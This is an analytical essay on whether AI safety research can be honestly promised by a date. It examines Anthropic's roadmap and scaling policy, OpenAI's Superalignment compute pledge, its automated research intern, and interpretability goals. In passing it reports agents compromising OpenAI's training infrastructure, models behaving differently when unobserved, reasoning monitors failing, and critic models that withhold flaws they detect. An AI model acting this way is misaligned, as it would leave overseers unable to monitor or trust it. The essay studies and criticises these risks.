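# Whether progress in AI safety research can honestly be promised on a schedule

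## What a dated research promise commits someone to

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing something nobody intended. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies regularly tell the public what research they will do, but less often when they will finish it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an in-house method of breaking its own safeguards that is at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for trying. In October it retired a goal about alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) wrote only that it would "publish more about our thinking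 in the future" when it retired that goal. Defenders of undated pledges say the science is too unsettled for deadlines and that people would game any fixed measure of progress. Critics reply that a company can at least put dates on its spending, its staffing and its reports.

Vague pledges are hard to hold anyone to. In 2023, several companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), these were often worded so loosely that it was unclear what companies had to do to satisfy them. Nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did, and two years later it was still highly uncertain from public information what they had done.

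### Promise, prediction and goal

"We will have a prototype by September" can be a prediction, a statement of a goal or a promise, and the speaker owes something different in each case. The philosopher David Owens (2006) distinguishes the three in *A simple theory of promising* with the example of a protest march. An organiser wants to know on Friday whether to keep you a seat on Saturday's coach. You have not made up your mind, but you expect to go, and you say so. That prediction obliges you not to mislead the organiser, to have reasonable grounds for what you say, and to give warning if you find out that you will not be there, but it does not oblige you to march. Announcing that you have decided to go does not oblige you to march either, provided you add that you are not promising. A promise does oblige you to march, even if you give timely warning that you will not be there.

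A prediction does not become a promise because the speaker is confident in it. In another of Owens's cases, you assure somebody that you will miss a party because your doctor says a vaccine will keep you in bed. Your assurance is more reliable than most people's stated intentions, yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, you are free to go to the party. Likewise, a research director who says she is 95% sure of a result has not promised to deliver it.

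A public goal is close to a decision announced with "but I'm not promising" attached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes the contents of its roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found the distinction hard to take seriously, since in his view the company's "commitments" were not commitments either: "We need new words for things." His complaint has some merit, but the policy does commit Anthropic to telling the public what happened to the goals, even though it doesn't commit the company to achieving them. Anthropic says it will publish updates on whether it achieves them and discuss any it misses in its periodic risk reports.

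Whether an outsider should want a prediction or a promise depends on what they need it for. A regulator deciding when to require a safety technique needs to know when the technique is likely to exist, and a well-grounded prediction is enough for that. Owens thinks promises serve a separate interest, which he calls an authority interest, by giving the promisee the right to require the act. Someone who wants to be able to object when a developer moves its safety staff to a product launch needs that right, which a forecast doesn't provide.

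All three kinds of statement can be honest under uncertainty. The speaker must intend what she says she intends (or simply be sincere, if she is making a prediction that involves no intention), have grounds for the confidence she expresses, and let the audience know how likely failure is. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Alida Liberman sets stricter conditions for promises, mainly with election campaigns in mind. The promised act must be morally permissible, the promise must not deceive, and the promiser must be firmly committed to the act and realistic about her own abilities. A candidate can meet all four conditions while promising a law that the legislature may block, so long as voters understand that risk. Liberman calls this external uncertainty. If the candidate instead suspects that she will give in to donors once elected, the uncertainty is internal, and a promise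 made in spite of it is either in bad faith or unrealistic.

The distinction applies fairly well to research, even though a company has no strength of will in the ordinary sense. An experiment may fail because the world is not as the researchers hoped, and a developer can disclose that risk and still promise the experiment in good faith. It may also fail because management took the computers away. A developer that expects to take them away when a competitor releases something should not promise the experiment, however easy the science is.

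Promises sometimes come with a stated level of confidence. In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old roadmap entries, Anthropic said it was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on data retention. For the safeguard-breaking method it claimed "moderate confidence", adding that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict". The labels help readers see which goal is riskier, but neither has a number attached. "Moderate" might mean 55% or 75%, so nobody can check afterwards whether the company's confidence was well judged.

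*Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef, 2015) defends promising only to try, using the example of an Olympic luger whose daughter begs her to promise a gold medal. The luger promises to try because other competitors and injuries are beyond her control and she does not want her daughter to rely on a win, not because her commitment is weak. *What's wrong with promising to try?* (Marušić, 2017) argues against such promises when an act is entirely up to us. In those cases, it holds, promising merely to try is always wrong because it makes our own choice look as if it depended on circumstances we cannot control.

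A pledge to "do our best" on safety research seems partly honest and partly evasive, because it usually covers two things at once. A company can't guarantee that it will discover how to align a very capable model, so it can only promise to try. But paying twenty people to work on the problem for a year is mostly up to the company, and promising only to try lets it choose not to later without admitting that it made a choice.

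### Five kinds of commitment

What a speaker commits to deliver matters as much as how firmly she commits to it. The examples below include some of Anthropic's roadmap goals, which specify what is to be delivered, as a commitment does, but are not as binding as a promise.

- An **input commitment** is a promise of resources, such as staff, money or computing power. OpenAI made one in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research.
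- An **output commitment** is a promise to finish a defined piece of work, whatever it finds. Anthropic's data-retention report, with a target date of April 1, 2026, was of this kind.
- An **outcome commitment** is a promise that a problem will be solved or a result reached. Anthropic's safeguard-breaking method had to match or exceed what all its outside testers together could find, so finishing the software was not enough.
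- A **reporting date** is a fixed date or interval for publishing what the organisation has done and found. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months.
- A **conditional commitment** takes effect when some event occurs, whatever the calendar says. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a well-known one: not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

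A developer can make several kinds of promise about the same project. In interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, a developer could promise ten researchers for a year (an input), a published trial of their best method on its newest model by June (an output), or a method that by June reliably detects when the model is lying (an outcome). If the method does not work, the developer can still keep the first two promises but will break the third.

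A well-drafted output commitment can be met even if the organization changes its mind. Under its roadmap, Anthropic will publish either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one by January 15, 2027. The drawback is that a page of explanation would satisfy the commitment.

Liberman points out that when the condition of a conditional promise is not met, the promiser owes nothing, not even an apology. A conditional commitment can therefore be weak if the promiser also decides whether the condition is met. Anthropic's current policy requires a published analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use may pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself makes that determination.

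### Why a likely result makes a risky promise

Outcome commitments are riskier than they look, for a reason that has nothing to do with anybody's sincerity. Suppose a result needs three pieces of work from three separate teams: a tool for reading a model's internal computations, a set of test models with deliberately planted faults, and a reliable way of scoring the tool. Each team has an 80% chance of finishing by the date, and the chances are independent. The probability that all three finish is

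0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. Every team leader can truthfully say "we'll probably make it", and the project as a whole is a coin toss. With five such pieces the figure falls to 33%. To be 80% sure of all three, the developer would need each team to be about 93% sure.

Real projects are rarely independent, so somebody setting a date would want to know how the teams' risks of failure are related. If a single obstacle would stop all three teams, the chance that all three succeed could be as high as 80%. If the teams tend to fail on different occasions, it could be as low as 40%.

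The developer can, however, promise a progress report with near certainty, because hardly anything except its own decision can prevent publication. The chance that at least one team finishes is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so there will almost certainly be finished work to describe. In the remaining 0.8% of cases, the developer can still publish a report saying that no team finished.

Missing a date is therefore also weak evidence of bad faith. A developer that said at the outset that the odds were about even was honest whether or not it succeeds. Announcing the result as expected with those odds would have misled people, even if the work came in on time.

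### The case for undated pledges, and the reply

The defence of undated research rests on two arguments. Both are reconstructed here from a common position, though named organisations have stated parts of them.

One argument against promising dates is that the science is unsettled, or *preparadigmatic*. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note by Dovetail, a group working on the theory of AI agents, applies it to AI alignment in general. An honest date requires breaking a project into steps, estimating each step from similar past work, and knowing what would count as finished. On this view, alignment researchers can do none of these reliably. A date would then be a guess that looks like a plan, and it would keep people working on a question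 after they had learned that it was the wrong one. Anthropic makes a narrower claim of this sort in its current policy, where it says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough.

The other argument rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. To make a research promise checkable, a developer has to name something observable, such as a test score or a deadline. Its staff then have reason to work towards that thing at the expense of the safety it was supposed to indicate. The pressure is worst where missing the target would have serious consequences for the developer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, 2026), an analysis of the company's 2026 policy rewrite, reports that one of the company's reasons for the change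 was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because doing so could have forced costly safeguards or a pause.

Deadlines can also distort work. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It said the extra days had improved the evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This supports the defence only a little, because three days is a small overrun and a developer that finds an interval too short can also add staff.

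The critics' reply, again reconstructed, is that these arguments count against outcome commitments and very little else. A developer doesn't need a settled science to hire researchers, reserve computing power, finish a defined experiment or publish on the first of March. These things are largely under its control, and if it pleads uncertainty about them, it is doing what Marušić objects to. A report that describes failures as well as scores is also harder to game than a single number, particularly if somebody outside the company reads it before publication.

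Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, make the most specific proposal of this kind. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals at relatively low cost. They object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, but they also think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it will not follow.

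Critics can point to the record of earlier pledges. In July 2026 no company scored above D+ for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of expert grades published by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. This is a good reason to distrust pledges that a company can revise at will, but it gives little reason to think that dates would have helped. The companies weakened conditional commitments about development, and they could have revised a research deadline just as easily.

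The defenders' best answer is probably that companies can game inputs too, for instance by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety research, and can publish reports on time with little in them. These promises may be easiest to keep because they demand so little. Anthropic says it publishes dated goals because they act as a "forcing function", a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If input commitments and reporting dates have that effect, the critics' proposal would speed up the research. Otherwise, it would still tell outsiders more about what a developer is doing, but the results would come no sooner.

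## OpenAI's four-year alignment goal and its dates for automated research

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave itself four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than any human. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company also pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

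In the announcement, OpenAI set a goal and committed resources to it, but hedged only the goal. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that "we're not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic. That is an honest way to state a goal, even without a probability of success. A footnote added that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers, so OpenAI could not meet the goal just by announcing that it had.

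### The plan and its interim points

In 2023 developers aligned chatbots largely by having people rate answers and training the model to produce answers that people rated highly. This stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it at very large scale to work out how to align smarter systems. To get there, the team wanted AI assistants to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious computations inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

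Leike explained the schedule that month in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and a solution early enough to be useful if AI advanced very fast. Working backwards from mid-2027, he gave two interim points:

- By mid-2025 the team would have a good sense of which techniques could make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy enough to take over much of the work. Most of what remained would be engineering.
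- By mid-2026 it would be mostly done with the automated researcher, assuming that AI models were capable enough by then.

The team would spend the last year using the automated researcher on the full problem. If models were still too weak in 2027, Leike said, the project would take longer "but for the best reasons", since superintelligence would be further away too. If AI advanced faster than expected, the team would have to change the plan. Filan then asked what would happen if the models were ready on time but the alignment methods were not. Leike replied, "Well, we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal, right?"

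Neither interim point came with a test, so an outsider in mid-2025 had no way to check whether anybody at OpenAI had "a good sense" of the right techniques. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the plan itself. He thought it tackled relatively easy problems in the hope that this would help with the hard ones, and he expected the team to run into some of the hard ones at the first step, since a human-level alignment researcher would probably already be a general and dangerous AI system. If he was right, two years for the research questions was very optimistic.

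OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, so the group that had set the first interim milestone, for mid-2025, no longer existed to report on it. OpenAI almost certainly missed it, judging by what the company's new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote over a year later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Monitoring may have worked better in 2025, since Pachocki described one of developers' main checks, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, as progressively failing. But a technique that weakens within a year or so as models improve would not meet Leike's standard of having only engineering left to do.

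The mid-2026 point is harder to assess. Leike had divided an alignment researcher's work into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which he expected the industry to automate anyway. His team was supposed to contribute by automating the second, which was working out what to study next, a question on which alignment experts often disagree.

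By the summer of 2026 the first group was well advanced. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The second group was further behind. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its use of AI agents, OpenAI reported that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Trust in the agents was also lacking. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised it, and it later paused some training for two weeks.

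The four years end in July 2027. A breakthrough before then is possible, but OpenAI's schedule is not based on one. The company now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that such a system could also do alignment research. That is about twenty months after Leike's date for mostly finishing an automated alignment researcher, and eight months after the deadline for using it to solve the whole alignment problem. Leike's allowance for slow progress covers some of this delay, but he made it for a case in which the danger had also receded, and Pachocki was warning in 2026 that the risks were growing.

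### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's promise of resources was the first part of its announcement to go wrong. Critics of undated pledges say that a company can at least make this kind of promise.

Leike told Filan that the team wanted a share of computing power large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, while leaving the company enough to train state-of-the-art models. "Secured to date", he said, meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. Filan asked whether the share would stay at about a fifth as the company acquired more. Leike said it depended on how things went, and that the team might need less than the pledged amount or might have to ask for more.

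Mowshowitz pointed out at the time that a fifth of the computing power secured to date is different from a fifth of future computing power, though he still thought the amount was far more than anyone had expected. The difference turned out to be large. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives the company's computing capacity, measured by power draw, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These are year-end values, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI's guide to its estimates of who uses AI chips. If the pledge covered a fifth of the 2023 figure, it came to 0.04 gigawatts.

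| End of year | Total capacity | A fifth of the 2023 capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.04 GW | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.04 GW | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 0.04 GW | 2.1% |
| 2026, if it triples again | 5.7 GW | 0.04 GW | 0.7% |

If capacity triples every year, the share after *n* years is 20% divided by 3ⁿ, or about 0.7% after three years.

This calculation is rough and could err in either direction. Newer chips do more work per watt, so electrical power understates the growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate the share after three years is only 0.3%. Counting purchase orders would raise the share. If by July 2023 OpenAI had already ordered everything it would be running at the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be 0.12 gigawatts, or about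 2% of the projected capacity for 2026. On any of these assumptions, OpenAI could have met the literal terms of its promise while giving the effort a very small part of its resources by the end.

The promise was also ambiguous about timing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, reports that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the amount. According to one source, it could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year for four years, or 1% or 2% each year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

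The pledge is four times as large on the first reading as on the second. If one unit is a year's use of all the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the first reading gives 0.8 units (20% a year for four years) and the second gives 0.2 (5% a year). If OpenAI's total capacity is 1 unit in the first year and triples annually, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over the four years. The pledge is then 2% of the company's computing over that period on the first reading and 0.5% on the second.

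OpenAI could have started with a small allocation in good faith. Leike said the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the computing power wisely, and the plan would need most of it late, when many copies of the automated researcher would be running. OpenAI could have published a schedule in 2023 that showed the allocation growing in this way. Without one, the company could describe almost any allocation as on track.

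The team's computing capacity never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn. They said the team received its share through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team's requests down. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

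Kahn's sources were anonymous, and his article has no figure for the share of compute the team received. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. Leike, however, wrote under his own name when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Only ten months of the four years had passed, so if the promise allowed most of the compute to come later, OpenAI had not yet broken it. But it is hard to believe that the company was reserving a large share for this team while refusing its requests for small amounts.

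The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power started. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, fired chief executive Sam Altman and the staff revolted until he returned. Another said that the team had been short from the beginning. They agreed that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it computing power. The pledge therefore depended on his standing in the company, since no rule protected the team's allocation once he lost that standing.

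In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI about its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Schatz's office, asked the company to describe the steps it was taking if it was going to keep the pledge, and to give the actual percentage if it was not. The question was badly drafted, because a company that answered yes did not have to give a number. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the promise by allocating 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote on social media that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

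Altman had a point about who could use the computing power, since the 2023 announcement said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the 20% for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the company's work on the safety of current models as additional. "Safety efforts" is a much broader purpose, so a 20% commitment to it would be easier to meet.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring, introduced as it paused some of its training, adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If monitoring added 20% to all of a company's ordinary computing, it would make up about 17% of the total. The company could then nearly satisfy Altman's version of the pledge without doing any research on superintelligence. Monitoring may even prevent more harm in the near term than that research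 would, but it isn't what OpenAI promised in 2023.

Difficulty of measurement is a poor excuse for OpenAI not to publish the share of computing power it gives to alignment. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that in one week of August, after new security rules, the GPUs (AI chips) assigned to its most capable class of models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other classes rose by 17.2%. A company that can break down a week's training workloads like this can also publish how much computing power it uses for alignment each quarter, although it would need to define which projects count. The increase in other classes offset about 85% of the fall, which suggests that researchers quickly found other uses for the freed chips. A promised share needs protecting because a safety team that leaves part of its allocation unused while it plans its next experiment will probably lose that part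 to other work.

### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI's next prominent research dates concerned what its AI could do. In an October 2025 post, reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*, Altman announced internal goals of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", but added, "We may totally fail at this goal". He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. During the livestream that introduced the dates, Altman had called them "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A reporter for The Information heard a "very specific prediction" from Pachocki in the same broadcast. OpenAI had therefore set a goal, and perhaps made a forecast, but these statements hardly amounted to a promise.

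On September 6, 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence it published was mostly about how much its researchers use AI agents and for what:

- By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day.
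- The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.
- Agents generally succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them in July than in January, at several levels of difficulty.
- Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

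The first figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, not how much useful work they produced, though Kahn described it as more than three days of research output for each day that a human works. At eight hours per workday, 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, roughly what you would get if every researcher left one agent running around the clock. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, likewise warns against picturing three additional researchers. OpenAI itself cautioned that its computing capacity had also grown, which might explain some of the extra experiments, and that the overall pace of research probably would not keep up with these numbers.

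The figure on human intervention is the most relevant to the definition. A task of four to eight hours takes at most one working day, whereas the definition mentions tasks of a few days, and OpenAI wrote that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The text of the post gives no success rate for tasks lasting several days. However, the definition allows for human direction, and a human intern who finishes a day's work with one or two corrections is doing fine.

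Gear Live (2026), a technology site, objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The objection is correct, and the details strengthen it somewhat. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Altman's post. Brown's preference for GPT-5.6 over an intern supports the result to some extent, but he also works for OpenAI.

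However, OpenAI had set out its standard six months before it graded itself. In March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. The article called the intern "autonomous", but by September the definition said "under human direction". This may be only a difference of emphasis, but an outside grader would have asked about it.

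On the evidence, OpenAI probably had something that fit its modest definition by the date it gave, though I would judge a grander claim differently. The second goal will be harder to grade. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes a system that conducts original research from start to finish, and people disagree about what counts as original. OpenAI could make its verdict in March 2028 much more convincing by letting outsiders choose the research problems beforehand.

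### Whether safety research could have had dates too

The September post gives a date for the automated researcher but not for aligning it. In the post, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Critics can fairly ask why OpenAI can name the month in which it hopes to automate research, but not a month for any part of the work that would make this safe.

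Novelty can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had built an automated researcher before either, yet OpenAI set dates for one and said it might totally fail. It had also set dates for alignment in 2023, when Leike gave a final date and two interim points, and said what he would do if the team missed.

The usual reply is that capability research has clearer tests. If an agent repairs a broken training script, the script runs, and OpenAI can compare how often this happens in January and in July. Alignment is harder to measure because a model that behaves well when people check it may behave differently when they don't. Leike told Filan that his biggest worry about AI systems was that "we don't actually really know how aligned they are", rather than poor alignment as such. He imagined a company with a valuable new model and a few experts who still have doubts. They ask for another week of tests,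 which prove inconclusive, then another, while the cost of waiting grows. A deadline would add to the pressure to call the model safe.

Pachocki's account of monitoring adds to this reply. Researchers can replace a capability test that has become too easy with a harder one, but when a model no longer writes out reasoning that reveals what it is doing, they lose a way of measuring it. This matters most for the newest models. A team that had promised in 2024 to reduce detected misbehaviour to some level by 2026 might have found its score improving while its detector got worse.

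Capability researchers also had a method they could extrapolate. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023, around when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, the company saw the first results that made it confident of scaling up reasoning models. Three years later, such models were carrying out research projects. The alignment team had promising preliminary experiments, but no technique that it could say would make a system reliably more trustworthy if given ten times as much computing power. Leike was looking for one, and said that turning computing power into alignment was really what the team wanted to do.

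These are good reasons to be wary of setting a date for solving alignment, but weaker reasons for setting no dates at all. The tests for the intern were not very clear either, as the dispute over its grade shows. OpenAI could announce success because it had chosen a modest definition and accepted its own measurements, whereas in 2023 it had said that a solution to alignment would have to convince the field. Some difference in standards makes sense, because if OpenAI is wrong about its intern, researchers waste some time correcting bad work, but if it is wrong about alignment, it may hand its research to a system that is deceiving it. Even so, OpenAI could have set modest definitions for the steps toward solving alignment.

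Leike described an experiment that would have been suitable. Researchers take a good answer, such as working code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show one of the two at random to a reviewer, who may or may not have an AI assistant, and record how often reviewers find the flaw. Next they train the assisting model to tell the sound version from the flawed one, and separately ask it to write a critique and check whether the critique mentions the flaw. To use invented numbers, if the model can tell the versions apart 90% of the time but mentions the flaw only 60% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. A large gap means that the model can detect problems that it leaves out of its critiques, so people who rely on those critiques will miss them.

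OpenAI could promise to run this experiment on each new model within three months and publish the gap, whatever its size. Filan raised a serious worry that training might produce a critic that is good at finding things that only look like flaws to people, and Leike agreed that this was a key problem. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked how the team would notice that it was failing, Leike mentioned measuring progress on individual parts of the plan and seeing how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz made the broader objection that success with GPT-5 might not be evidence about superintelligence, and that some methods that would eventually work might fail on weaker models. These objections limit what anyone should conclude from a good result, but they don't make it difficult to run the experiment by June.

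OpenAI's capability dates may also look more dependable because the company put more resources behind them. Altman called the automated-research goals the "core thrust of our research program", and the company's computing capacity was tripling every year. The alignment team had to ask for chips and was turned down. Missing a date under those conditions is weak evidence that the science was too unsettled to schedule, because OpenAI never tried the schedule with the resources it had announced. A future alignment team with guaranteed resources might also miss its dates, but it would do so for scientific reasons.

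The 2023 plan made alignment work depend on capable models, which makes it hard to set calendar dates for that work. Leike's interim points suggest a way around this, since he wanted to know how to align the automated researcher a year before it was ready. OpenAI could revive that idea by naming the checks that must work before its 2028 system does research with less supervision, so that the deadline depends on when the model arrives. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for something similar across the industry. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on a ceiling for how intelligent such systems become and to have safeguards in place before every increase.

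## Interpretability's 2027 target and the argument from an unsettled science

Even with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, the Superalignment team might have been trying to schedule something that nobody can schedule. That is the core of the case for undated pledges, which has three steps:

1. An honest date for a research result requires methods that are known to work, tasks that researchers can separate and estimate, and similar past projects to compare with.
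2. Alignment lacks these, because its researchers do not agree on the problems, the methods or the tests of success.
3. So nobody can honestly promise an alignment result by a given date.

Interpretability is a good test case because the head of a frontier developer set a 2027 target for it in 2025, and its methods have changed a lot since then.

### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes how people studied light before Newton. Some thought light was particles given off by objects, while others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye. Each school paid most attention to the phenomena it could explain best. No writer could take a shared body of belief for granted, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

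The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century, until Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin's account had gaps, but rival schools also wanted to explain the jar, and most of them eventually adopted the theory. Kuhn calls such an achievement a paradigm. Scientists who share one spend most of their time on what he calls puzzles, where they know what an acceptable answer looks like and can assume there is one. He contrasts puzzles with problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, which may have no solution.

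This contrast supports the first step of the argument better than the word "preparadigmatic" does. Someone who promises to solve a puzzle by June risks being slow, while someone who promises to solve a problem that may have no solution also risks looking for one that doesn't exist.

But Kuhn was not writing about deadlines, and a paradigm doesn't make dates reliable. Mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and still needed more than 350 years to find one. A paradigm isn't always necessary either, since researchers who disagree about a field's foundations may still agree on how to check a particular result.

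### Whether the label fits alignment

Alignment resembles Kuhn's early sciences in some ways. Researchers start from different ideas of what an aligned system would be, and a newcomer often needs to know who wrote a piece to see how it relates to the rest of the field. Researchers also disagree about how difficult the problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

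Some alignment researchers think the field should not want a single paradigm, because it is searching for a solution rather than explaining a phenomenon such as light, and people can define the problem in several ways. They have to define "AI systems" and "well-behaved", work out what those definitions imply, and then solve the resulting problem. On this view, a group can have settled methods for its own version of the problem and could set dates for results within it, but not for everyone else agreeing that it had chosen the right version.

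Others object that people who call alignment preparadigmatic often misread Kuhn as saying that researchers should spend a lot of time explaining their approaches to one another so that a common one can emerge. But Franklin's theory won because it solved a problem that other schools recognised as important. If alignment is in the same position, each camp should find out which problems the others care about and solve one. This is the better reading of Kuhn, and it weakens the second step of the argument. Camps that share few assumptions can still be impressed by the same result, so a developer could promise to attempt such a result.

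Testing is a more serious difficulty. Success on today's models may not be evidence about much more capable ones, as Mowshowitz argued in objecting to OpenAI's plan. The rival schools of electricity could at least experiment on the same jar, but alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, so even if they agreed on methods, they could not confirm by a set date that those systems will be safe.

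### Amodei's goal

On 24 April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on the need to understand how AI models work inside. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The headline of Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, comes from that sentence.

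Amodei had two main reasons for wanting progress in interpretability soon. He thought a model's behaviour was unreliable evidence of whether it deceives people, and compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked.

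His optimism came from recent progress. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers had found a way to separate them with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few entries in a very large dictionary. They hoped each entry, or "feature", would stand for one concept. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models and had begun to trace how features trigger one another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates "Texas" and then "Austin".

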